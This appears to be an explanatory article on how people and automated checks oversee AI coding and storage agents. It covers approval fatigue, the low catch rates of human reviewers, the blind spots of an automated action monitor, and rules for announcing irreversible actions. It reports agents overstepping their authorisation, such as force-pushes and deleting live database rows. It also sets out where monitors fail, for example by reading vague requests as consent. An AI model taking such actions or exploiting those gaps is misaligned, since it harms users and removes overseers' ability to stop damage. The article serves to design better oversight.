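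The filter also lets a fifth of the harmful deletions through without a human check. If the person still recognises only half of the rest, the net benefit falls from $43.24 to about $39.45 per deletion, because the savings from shorter delays do not make up for the harm that gets through. The filter increases the net benefit only if the person, with far fewer announcements to read, recognises about 55 per cent or more of the harmful deletions they still check.

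An automated reviewer can also make the same mistake as the agent. If both rely on an out-of-date volume name, the reviewer will let the deletion go ahead at once. When the reviewer does hold an action overnight, the engineer who has to decide may be asleep.

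## What reviewers catch when an action is announced

The catch rate is the share of harmful announced actions that the overseer stops. Giving people more time raises the catch rate only if they use the time to read. In an experiment with more than a thousand software testers, about six in seven approved a dangerous command when a coding agent asked permission to run it and waited for their answer.

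### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026, when it made its automated check the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

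Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, and the other figures in the table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
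| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added almost nothing to the check. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed, so they were less likely to catch the commands that the check missed. The 5 per cent rate is imprecise because it is based on only six refusals.

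The testers had no project of their own to lose, so a developer whose customer records are at stake might read more carefully. However, the testers knew about the evaluation, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its product, and it does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, even though a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every dangerous command. The commands in the test were clearly dangerous, and it is much harder to recognise the danger in deleting a volume that looks like an old test copy. These are good reasons not to expect exactly 13.6 per cent elsewhere, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

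### Fatigue, false alarms and rare dangers

The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. This is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers more requests for permission. The automated check blocked about the same share however long the session lasted. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it did not, some of the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

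Psychologists have known about such declines since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth found that people watching a moving pointer for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. Watching for rare events for a long time is tiring, even without distractions.

Familiarity also makes people less careful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when these looked like ones they already knew. Alarm researchers also describe a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms respond late or not at all. An ordinary permission prompt is not exactly a false alarm, because it does not warn that anything is wrong. But if prompts for dangerous and harmless commands look the same, people learn that a prompt is no sign of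 danger.

Fatigue accounts for only a small part of the misses in Anthropic's experiment, so shorter sessions would help only a little. If every tester had done as well as those early in a session, about 83 per cent would still have approved the dangerous command.

People do much better when harmful actions are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately stopped roughly 60 per cent of those seven, by a calculation from Yan's figures, and an automated reviewer stopped roughly 54 per cent. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, half of the requests were unsafe, and people who saw only a short description refused 45 per cent of them.

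The rarity of dangerous requests may not fully explain the difference. Participants in these two experiments only had to review, while Anthropic's testers were also coding. Yan's prompts also described actions in everyday language. Still, a real overseer is more like Anthropic's testers, with other work to do and very few dangerous requests.

### Do people read plans more carefully?

In everyday use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone does not show carelessness. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer with no other objections would approve 99.9 per cent. The experiment is better evidence because every tester saw a command they should have refused.

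Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users automatically approve everything in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users give the agent more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make such decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than trust.

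Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them, compared with 3 per cent of single commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. If so, an agent might do better to announce a whole plan than to announce each command separately.

But a plan contains many decisions, and people can object to any of them. Suppose a plan contains 16 decisions, and the user objects to each as often as to a single command. If the objections are independent, the probability of rejecting the plan is

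1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39.

The whole difference could therefore arise even if reviewers read no more closely. The number 16 is invented to fit, but a programming task could plausibly involve that many decisions.

People also reject safe plans because they want the task done differently. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked for the same company as the researchers. One developer told the agent which of several workable approaches to take and asked it to follow the company's coding practices. Others settled the design in advance because changing the code later was more work. A user with such preferences may reject several plans without considering whether any step is dangerous.

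The interviews partly support Anthropic, because many of the developers put real effort into plans. But several treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. One said he looked at the plan and did not care what happened in between. Such a reviewer could reject an awkward design in the plan but miss a deletion that the plan didn't include.

To test directly whether people notice dangers in plans, researchers could put a dangerous step into some plans, as Anthropic did with single commands, and count how many people object to that step. Until someone does this, the 39 per cent is good evidence that people have opinions about plans, but only weak evidence that they would notice a danger in one.

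### The automated check as a reviewer

Claude Code can read and search files, and edit those inside the project, without being checked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a language model compares every other action with the user's instructions and with more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage. The model first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reconsiders the case with more reasoning.

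On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, adding the second look to the quick answer cut the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. But the full process missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user authorised. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the model treated this as permission for a force-push, a command that can overwrite the project's shared history.

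The deletion in the storage example would test the same weakness. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls (or the agent's explanations, which could mislead it), so it would miss that somebody wrote to the volume eleven minutes ago. It could still block the deletion, because the engineer asked for a general tidy-up and never named that volume. Anthropic describes a similar case, in which a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name. But the check might also treat "tidy up" as permission, as it did with "clean up". Nobody has published a test of this case.

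Data from real use offer some support for the check. Anthropic had a model grade coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which people approved actions manually, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent of those that used the check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the figures exclude unflagged sessions.

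In October, Anthropic announced that it would also make the check the default in most of its Claude apps. It still says the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. Such reviewers may well exist. Each tester in the experiment saw only one dangerous command, so an average of 13.6 per cent could include a few excellent reviewers among many who hardly read the prompts. A company that relies on human approval for its most important systems should find out how well its own reviewers catch dangerous commands.

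### Checking without finding the fault

Even people who check may look in the wrong place. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each and an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had an obvious fault that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks did not reveal. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

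One task was to add up a customer's charges. The faulty code ignored refunds, so running the supplied example again did not reveal the defect. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen it, because the balance would not have been zero. The table covers the 71 attempts with silent defects for which the researchers had a result.

| What the participant did | Number of attempts |
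|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk that mattered for the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 out of 71, or 39 per cent. The most common failure was to check something, but not the right thing. Five attempts failed even though the evidence was already on the screen.

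Participants were no less confident when they were wrong. They rated their confidence four or five out of five in 79 per cent of the failed attempts for which they gave a rating. Experience helped. The six beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39 per cent and the seven advanced ones 57 per cent. How often people used AI agents made no detectable difference.

Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded participants' eye movements, heart activity and breathing, which might in principle show whether an overseer is paying attention. Eye movements differed slightly between successful and failed attempts overall, but the differences mostly disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared attempts by the same person. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish success from failure. Time was more informative, as participants spent 10.8 minutes on average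 when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. They also typed for a smaller share of that time when they caught it. Some of the extra minutes may have gone into fixing the code, so taking longer does not necessarily mean reviewing more carefully.

Seeing one failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious fault, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result is tentative because it comes from only six people, but it fits the older finding, which Dissanayake and colleagues cite, that people monitor a machine less closely when it usually works.

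These participants were reviewing finished code, though they could still correct it before handing it over. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 22 people using websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked in the company's favour. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. They could pause a recording, let it play to show approval, or skip it to object.

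People avoided the manipulation more often with the agent than alone for ten of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two, according to the detailed results, although the text of the study gives 14 improvements. For harmful default settings, the share who avoided the trap rose from 33 to 80 per cent. But many ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, which had no drawback because the agent was only a recording. Nor did they necessarily understand the trap, since they said they had noticed no manipulation in 66 per cent of the tasks they watched the agent do, compared with 59 per cent of those they did alone.

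Several participants looked only at the product the agent had selected and ignored the others on the page, a narrowing of attention that the researchers call "attentional tunnelling". Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions and often missing something, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Yet participants almost always checked when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm an important step, such as placing an order. Occasional, explicit requests may therefore get more attention than a constant view of the agent's work.

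The developers in the interviews rarely watched their agents. They skimmed summaries, relied on test results and became suspicious when a run took unusually long. This is more reasonable for the small tasks most of them assigned than for a night of unattended work.

A correct-looking result can also hide the wrong method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test, and the scientists found the mistake only when they examined the steps. An announcement such as "calculate average speed" would not have revealed the error.

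### Testing an intervention by replaying the run

An overseer who stops an action rarely learns what would have happened otherwise. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents a way to measure this for AI supervisors. Its agents did office work for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, a separate AI supervisor saw the run so far and the pending action. It could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with a different one. It did not know whether the run would succeed.

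The simulation can return to exactly the same state as often as necessary. After an intervention, the software goes back to the moment before the action, carries out the replacement and lets the same agent finish the task. It does this five times, then another five times with the agent's original action. The effect of the intervention is

(successes with the replacement ÷ 5) − (successes with the original action ÷ 5).

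If the agent succeeds in all five runs with the replacement and in one of five with the original action, the effect is 80 percentage points. The effect is negative if the agent succeeds less often with the replacement. The runs with the original action are necessary because an agent sometimes corrects itself on a second attempt, and the supervisor should get no credit for that.

Five supervisors watched 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure. They intervened in at least 59 of those 62, but this raised the success rate by only 31 to 46 percentage points. In the 25 runs that were heading for success, they intervened between one and eight times, with almost no effect on the outcome. Recognizing which runs to stop was evidently much easier than choosing an action that would save them.

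When Canale and Soulis gave GPT-6.1 Sol a complete failed run and asked for one correction, its corrections raised the success rate by 45 points, compared with 31 points when it watched the same runs live. In live runs, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document or record, after which the agent could still make the original mistake. A company should therefore test a supervisor on live decisions, even if it explains past failures well. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, was one of the two best live supervisors.

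The test has important limits. It used one simulated business with small models as agents, and about seven in ten runs were failing, far more than most overseers would see. A run counted as successful only if the agent completed the task correctly, so these figures are not catch rates. In the storage example, stopping the deletion would save the records, but the run would still count as a failure if the tidying remained unfinished.

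The method could also help with human reviewers, though nobody appears to have tried this. A company could show reviewers actions from a copy of its systems, then replay each decision to find out whether a veto had prevented harm or only blocked useful work.

### What a telegraph has to contain

Better information can help people who are already paying attention. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to each review 12 requests, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is harmless, so the request looks fine to anyone who does not know where the file's contents came from.

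Each volunteer used one of four displays. The fullest display showed the user's original instruction above the exact action. It also gave a one-sentence description of the combined effect, with links to the earlier steps that supported it. It contained the same facts as the log but organised them differently.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Good requests refused | Median time |
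|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action added | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Original instruction and a log of earlier steps added | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts organised around the effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further improvement from the log to the organised version may have been due to chance. After statistical adjustment, the organised version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

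The fuller displays also led people to refuse more good requests. Suppose an agent announces 1,000 actions and ten are harmful. At these rates, changing from the short description to the fullest display would stop about three more harmful actions and 58 more good ones. The change would be well worth it under the invented losses from the earlier storage example, which were $10,000 for each harmful deletion and $100 for each wrong veto. But the volunteers expected trouble, and reviewers who see one harmful action in a hundred might ignore the fullest display too.

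The experiment and the other studies suggest four things that an announcement should contain. The evidence is stronger for some than for others.

- **The target.** The announcement should give the exact volume, file or recipient, taken from the command itself. In the experiment, adding such details raised the share of unsafe requests that people refused from 45 to 57 per cent.
- **The effect.** The reviewer needs to know what will change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds 31 in which approval prompts did not tell users enough. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains.
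- **Whether anyone can undo it.** *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends making this visible in permission prompts. The participants who watched Operator also wanted to make decisions that were hard to reverse themselves. None of these experiments measured whether showing this information raises the catch rate.
- **What is unusual.** The reviewer should see the fact that makes this action different from a routine one. The evidence for this is indirect.

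In the storage example, the announcement could read: "Delete volume test-copy-3, 400 gigabytes. This also deletes its only backups and cannot be undone. You asked for old test copies to be removed, but this volume was last written to eleven minutes ago." The last sentence alone gives an engineer a reason to stop the deletion.

Passi and Singh describe a scientist who looks for this kind of clue when an agent analyses how a fly walks. He plots the positions of the fly's left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions. If they do not, he knows at once that something is wrong. The plot is far quicker to check than a full record, which can be long. In another case they mention, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, about 7,200 words, to answer one question about presidents' birthplaces. But a clue reveals only some mistakes. If the agent attaches every label one video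 frame too early or too late, the legs still alternate and the plot looks fine.

The software that prepares the announcement has to find the unusual fact, and it will sometimes fail. When Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor behind their display separately, it detected 89 per cent of 120 violations. A reviewer who expects a warning whenever something is wrong may approve the missed violations more readily. If the software describes half of all deletions as unusual, engineers will soon learn to skip the warning, so it should appear only when the action differs from what the user asked for or from what the agent normally does.

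## Which actions to announce, and how often

People catch fewer dangerous actions as they answer more prompts, so an agent that announces everything makes its important warnings less effective. But if it announces too little, it may build twenty steps on an early mistake or delete something that nobody can restore. There is a good mathematical model for deciding how often to check for mistakes that only waste work, but actions that could do permanent damage need a different rule.

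### Placing checks in a long task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people use existing agents for tasks such as planning a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most checked whether the result was what they wanted and, if it wasn't, went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent what to do differently, and it redid the work from that step onwards.

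The researchers turned this routine into a model. Each step has its own probability of success, and once a step fails, all the later ones count as wrong too. Suppose the user last found the work correct after step i and will next check it after step j. The expected time still needed is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)].

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. V(j) is the expected time from step j to the end of the task if the user places all later checks as well as possible. Frequent checks increase the time spent confirming. Rare checks leave the user more steps to search for the mistake and the agent more steps to redo.

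The paper's example has five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The time spent typing corrections doesn't affect where the checks should go, because the user has to correct every mistake in any case.

The calculation starts at the end, where there is always a check. When only step 5 remains, the user spends one unit confirming it. With a probability of 0.15 it is wrong, so the user inspects it, the agent redoes it, and both are back where they were:

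V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), which gives V(4) ≈ 1.53.

When steps 4 and 5 remain, the user can check after step 4 or wait until step 5. Checking after step 4 takes an expected 2.96 units of time and waiting takes 2.39, so waiting is better. The table shows the expected time for each possible next check, calculated by working backwards in this way, with the best choice in bold.

| Next step to run | Check after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
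|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | | | | | **1.53** |
| Step 4 | | | | 2.96 | **2.39** |
| Step 3 | | | 3.67 | 3.52 | **3.22** |
| Step 2 | | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.77 | 5.94 |
| Step 1 | 7.69 | **7.51** | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |

If all goes well, the user checks after step 2, once the two least reliable steps are over, and again after step 5. If the first check shows that step 2 went wrong, the agent restarts there and the user next checks after step 3. The task takes an expected 7.51 units, not counting the first run of each step, compared with 8.96 if the user checks after every step and 9.68 if the user checks only at the end.

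### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules with a simulated agent, which let them control where mistakes occurred. The agent shopped online in 8 steps, edited images in 12, or played the cooking game *Overcooked* in 16. For each kind of task, 48 participants supervised one run with scheduled checks and a similar run with a single check at the end.

Scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.54 per cent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The reduction was about 17 per cent for shopping, 7 per cent for image editing and 16 per cent for *Overcooked*. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 per cent) preferred the scheduled checks and seven the single check.

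Most of the benefit came from catching early mistakes. When the agent went wrong early, scheduled checks reduced the time taken by about 29 per cent. They reduced it by only 2 per cent when the mistake came in the middle, and increased it by 4.5 per cent when it came late. People spent more time confirming in total, but each check was 38 per cent shorter because it covered fewer steps.

The saving would probably be smaller in everyday work. Six of the seven runs each participant saw contained a mistake, but at the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain none, and in those runs extra checks only take up time. The experiment also compared the schedule with just one alternative. In simulations, the schedule did only slightly better than the best one with randomly placed checks, so the number of checks may matter more than their position when all steps are equally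 reliable.

Users' expectations are a poor guide to that number. Many participants thought shopping was too trivial to need much checking, although agents often failed at it. A company should therefore set the schedule from measured error rates. More reliable agents need fewer checks. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when each step had at most a 70 per cent chance of success, and only one check, at the end, when that chance was 99 per cent.

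### A separate rule for irreversible actions

The model assumes that the agent can redo any work it gets wrong. Even if step 5 deletes the company's customer records, the model allows one unit of time for the repair. Its checks also come after a step, when the records are already gone. A more reliable agent gets fewer checks, however much its last step could destroy. Zhou and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions.

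The model also assumes that a user who checks always finds the mistake. In the first study, participants failed to identify an existing mistake in five of the 40 trials, and reviewers of dangerous commands have done far worse.

A rule for irreversible actions can use four quantities:

- p is the probability that the action is harmful.
- L is the loss if nobody can recover anything.
- u is the share of that loss that remains after any recovery, from 0 for a perfect undo to 1 for no undo at all.
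- q is the probability that the reviewer recognises the harmful action and stops it.

The product pLu is the lasting loss to expect if nobody reviews the action. An announcement prevents a share q of it, so announcing is worthwhile if

pLuq > k,

where k is the cost of the announcement. In the earlier storage example, the wait costs $5.25 and wrongly stopped deletions cost about $5. Adding a dollar for the reviewer's time brings k to roughly $11. The table applies the rule to three of the agent's actions, again with invented numbers, and assumes that the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones.

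| Action | p | L | u | Expected lasting loss | Loss prevented by announcing | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the volumes | 0.01 | $10 | 1 | $0.10 | $0.05 | Record it in the log |
| Disconnect a volume and keep it for 30 days | 0.01 | $10,000 | 0.03 | $3 | $1.50 | Go ahead, but show it on the screen |
| Delete a volume and its only backups | 0.01 | $10,000 | 1 | $100 | $50 | Announce it and wait |

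Disconnecting the wrong volume causes a short outage, which is why 3 per cent of the loss remains.

The rule is misleading when the reviewer catches few mistakes. At the 13.6 per cent catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, announcing the deletion prevents $13.60 of loss and is barely worthwhile. At the 5 per cent rate for testers who had already answered 50 prompts, it prevents only $5, so under the rule the agent would not announce it, even though the deletion still has an expected loss of $100. In that case, the company should make the action reversible or forbid it. Replacing the deletion with a 30-day disconnection cuts the expected loss to $3 without needing anyone's attention.

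A company can estimate p from its own records of how often similar deletions turned out to be wrong. It should not use the agent's estimate, because the agent believes that the volume is an old test copy. The company can also treat unusual cases separately. If one in five deletions of recently used volumes is a mistake, the expected loss for that group is $2,000 per deletion. The company should likewise use the cloud provider's settings, rather than the agent's judgment, to determine whether anyone can undo the action.

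*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a simpler policy of always requiring approval for irreversible actions. It also recommends more scrutiny for actions that affect other people, cost a lot or are new in that context. A fixed rule has an advantage over the formula when harm is rare and enormous, because nobody can estimate p well. But the guide counts every email as irreversible, so an agent that answers 300 routine customer emails a day would have to ask for approval 300 times.

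*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a low-risk list, and sends only the rest to a person. Which list an action belongs on depends on how reversible it is and how much damage it could do. The software blocks safe actions if the categories are too coarse, and keeping the categories up to date becomes a burden if they are too fine.

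Each announcement also takes some of the reviewer's attention away from the others. Suppose the storage agent deletes five volumes a day and disconnects 40. If it announces only the deletions and the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones, this prevents an expected loss of $250 a day. If it announces all 45 actions, nine times as many, and the catch rate falls to 30 per cent, this prevents only $186 a day.

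Designers can ration announcements. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a general formula that subtracts the harm from interruptions, questions, mistakes and lost privacy from the benefit of an action. It also describes budgets that limit such harm. If an agent could make only ten announcements a day, for example, designers would have to reserve them for the actions where a warning prevents the most loss.

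### Few announcements, visible work

Irreversible actions appear to be rare. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that announced only its irreversible actions would make about eight announcements per 1,000 tool calls.

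The figure is a rough guide. Claude judged each call from its context, without seeing the customer's wider system, and could not always tell real work from a test. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where much of the work is easy to undo. An agent used to clean up storage would have a much higher share of irreversible calls, and even if only one call in a thousand is irreversible, that call can do great damage.

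The same study shows how people's supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. (A turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and the next.)

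Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder was more sceptical, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more corrections. Most interruptions seem to be ordinary steering, judging by the reasons for them. In 32 per cent of cases users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study does not show how many interruptions prevented serious harm.

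Still, people can only interrupt work they can see. An agent that announces eight actions in a thousand should show the other 992 in a form users can skim, such as a list of finished and current steps. Anthropic advises developers to give users a reliable view of what an agent is doing and simple ways to intervene, and argues against laws that would require approval for every action. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer restrictions, but its own test of reviewers supports the advice.

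Seeing what an agent does comes too late to stop a deletion that takes a single call, but it helps with mistakes that develop over many steps. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already combined setting limits before the agent started, agreeing on a plan with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. One of these methods can still cover actions that are not worth announcing.

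### Predicting when a user will step in

Some researchers have tried to learn the right moments from users' behaviour. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, 20 people completed 400 web tasks with an agent and could take over at any time. They stepped in to correct mistakes, to add preferences they had not mentioned, and to help with awkward pages. Their habits fell into four groups:

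- Hands-off users rarely intervened.
- Hands-on users intervened often and worked alternately with the agent.
- Collaborative users made brief, early corrections and handed control back.
- Takeover users stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves.

The researchers trained language models to predict whether the user would intervene, based on the task so far, the current page and the agent's proposed action. In the test data, users intervened at about 37 of 251 steps. The best model was right 85.3 per cent of the time, the same as a program that always predicts no intervention. Judging by its other published scores, it correctly predicted about eight of the 37 interventions and raised about eight false alarms.

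The model did better on a measure of timing, which rewards asking at the exact step where the user intervened and penalises asking too early. It scored 0.30 out of 1, compared with 0.15 for asking at every step and zero for never asking. Users seemed to appreciate even this modest ability. The 36.8 per cent rise in ratings for the agent that used such predictions comes from 16 people, four from the original group and 12 who had not used the older agent.

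In *Toward Interactive Web Agents*, Sun and Kok (2025) use a statistical model to infer whether the agent is in a confident state or should pause for the user. They applied it to simulated hotel bookings.

A model that predicts when people will step in can miss cases where they should. An engineer who sees "delete test-copy-3" would probably let it pass, so a model trained on that engineer's behaviour would learn that no announcement is needed. The problem is clearest with the hands-off users, whom the researchers left out of the training data because they provided no interventions to learn from. An agent relying on a model fitted to those users would never ask them anything. These predictions are useful for questions of taste, such as which hotel to book, but an agent should announce an irreversible action even to someone who has never objected to one.

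### One person and several agents

An engineer who supervises one agent may have to read eight announcements a day, but with ten agents there could be eighty, some arriving at the same moment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure.

Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can handle, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot stays active and how long a person has to spend with it. In a common version,

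fan-out = (time the machine can work alone ÷ time it needs from the person) + 1.

If an agent works alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person could in theory supervise six, but would be busy every minute. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Each agent takes up two minutes in every 12, so the limit is four agents.

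Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the formula. A machine may have to wait because the person is dealing with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. If each agent waits three minutes on average, fan-out falls to 10 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1 = 3. In their simulation of people supervising drones, including these waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators did not notice that a drone needed them. Capacity fell by 36 per cent even when the drones were highly automated and operators handled only exceptions.

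People may also misjudge how long a machine can safely work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this time from how long a person believes the machine can work alone. Its model predicted fan-out, the number of machines one person can manage, better than two common models, which overestimated it. An engineer who trusts an agent for thirty minutes when it tends to go wrong after ten will return too late, even with only one agent to supervise.

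Software developers already face these problems. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers, who most commonly ran three coding agents at once. They often missed errors and requests for clarification, and sometimes discovered much later that an agent had been waiting for an answer. The paper also presents a tool that helps users divide up the work and shows every agent on one dashboard, where an agent's card blinks when it needs attention.

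Sixteen developers tried short programming projects with and without the tool. With it, they ran an average of 3.25 agents at once at their peak, compared with 2.31 without it, and completed 63 per cent more tasks per minute. They also rated themselves better at noticing when an agent had finished or needed them, at 6.19 out of 7 compared with 3.63. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tool evidently helped people notice requests without making the agents' work easier to judge, and participants were not asked to review the code. Long and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 56 per cent of developers accepted malicious code even though a monitor had warned them about it.

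Simultaneous announcements are a particular danger when each has a time limit. Suppose two agents each announce a deletion with a 60-second window, and the engineer needs 40 seconds for each decision. The second decision comes after 80 seconds, which is 20 seconds too late. If a group of agents announces ten deletions an hour at random times, the probability that at least one arrives in any given minute is

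1 − exp(−10/60) ≈ 0.15.

At forty an hour, it is 0.49.

Action games limit how many enemies can attack at once, and software could similarly limit how many agents demand attention at once. It would show an engineer overseeing several agents one irreversible action at a time, and start the next countdown only after the engineer had decided on the current action. Urgent actions, such as isolating a server to stop a fault from spreading, could move to the front of the queue. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a queue helps people catch a larger share of mistakes, and it doesn't give the engineer more time to review. If the agents together announce 100 deletions an hour and each takes 40 seconds to review, every hour of announcements requires about 67 minutes of review. The queue would keep growing until the company ran fewer agents, added a reviewer or made more of the deletions reversible.

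## What happens when nobody answers

An engineer who is asleep or has too many announcements to read will leave some unanswered, so the software needs a rule for what happens next. Under an approval gate, the action waits until the overseer approves it. Under a veto window, the action goes ahead after a set time unless the overseer objects, so silence counts as approval. If the storage agent announces at 3:00 a.m. that it will delete a volume, an approval gate holds the deletion until the engineer wakes up and responds, while a 60-second veto window lets the agent delete the volume at 3:01.

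### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) already drew this distinction in its study of the remote control of undersea vehicles. It proposed ten levels of automation, which *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) lists in full. The table applies them to the storage example.

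| Level | What the computer does | In the storage example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves everything to the person | The engineer finds and deletes the volume |
| 2 to 4 | Suggests every option, a few or only one | The agent lists volumes that look unused |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | Approval gate |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | Veto window |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | The engineer gets a message after the deletion |
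| 8 and 9 | Acts, then tells the person only if asked, or only if it chooses to | The deletion may appear in a log |
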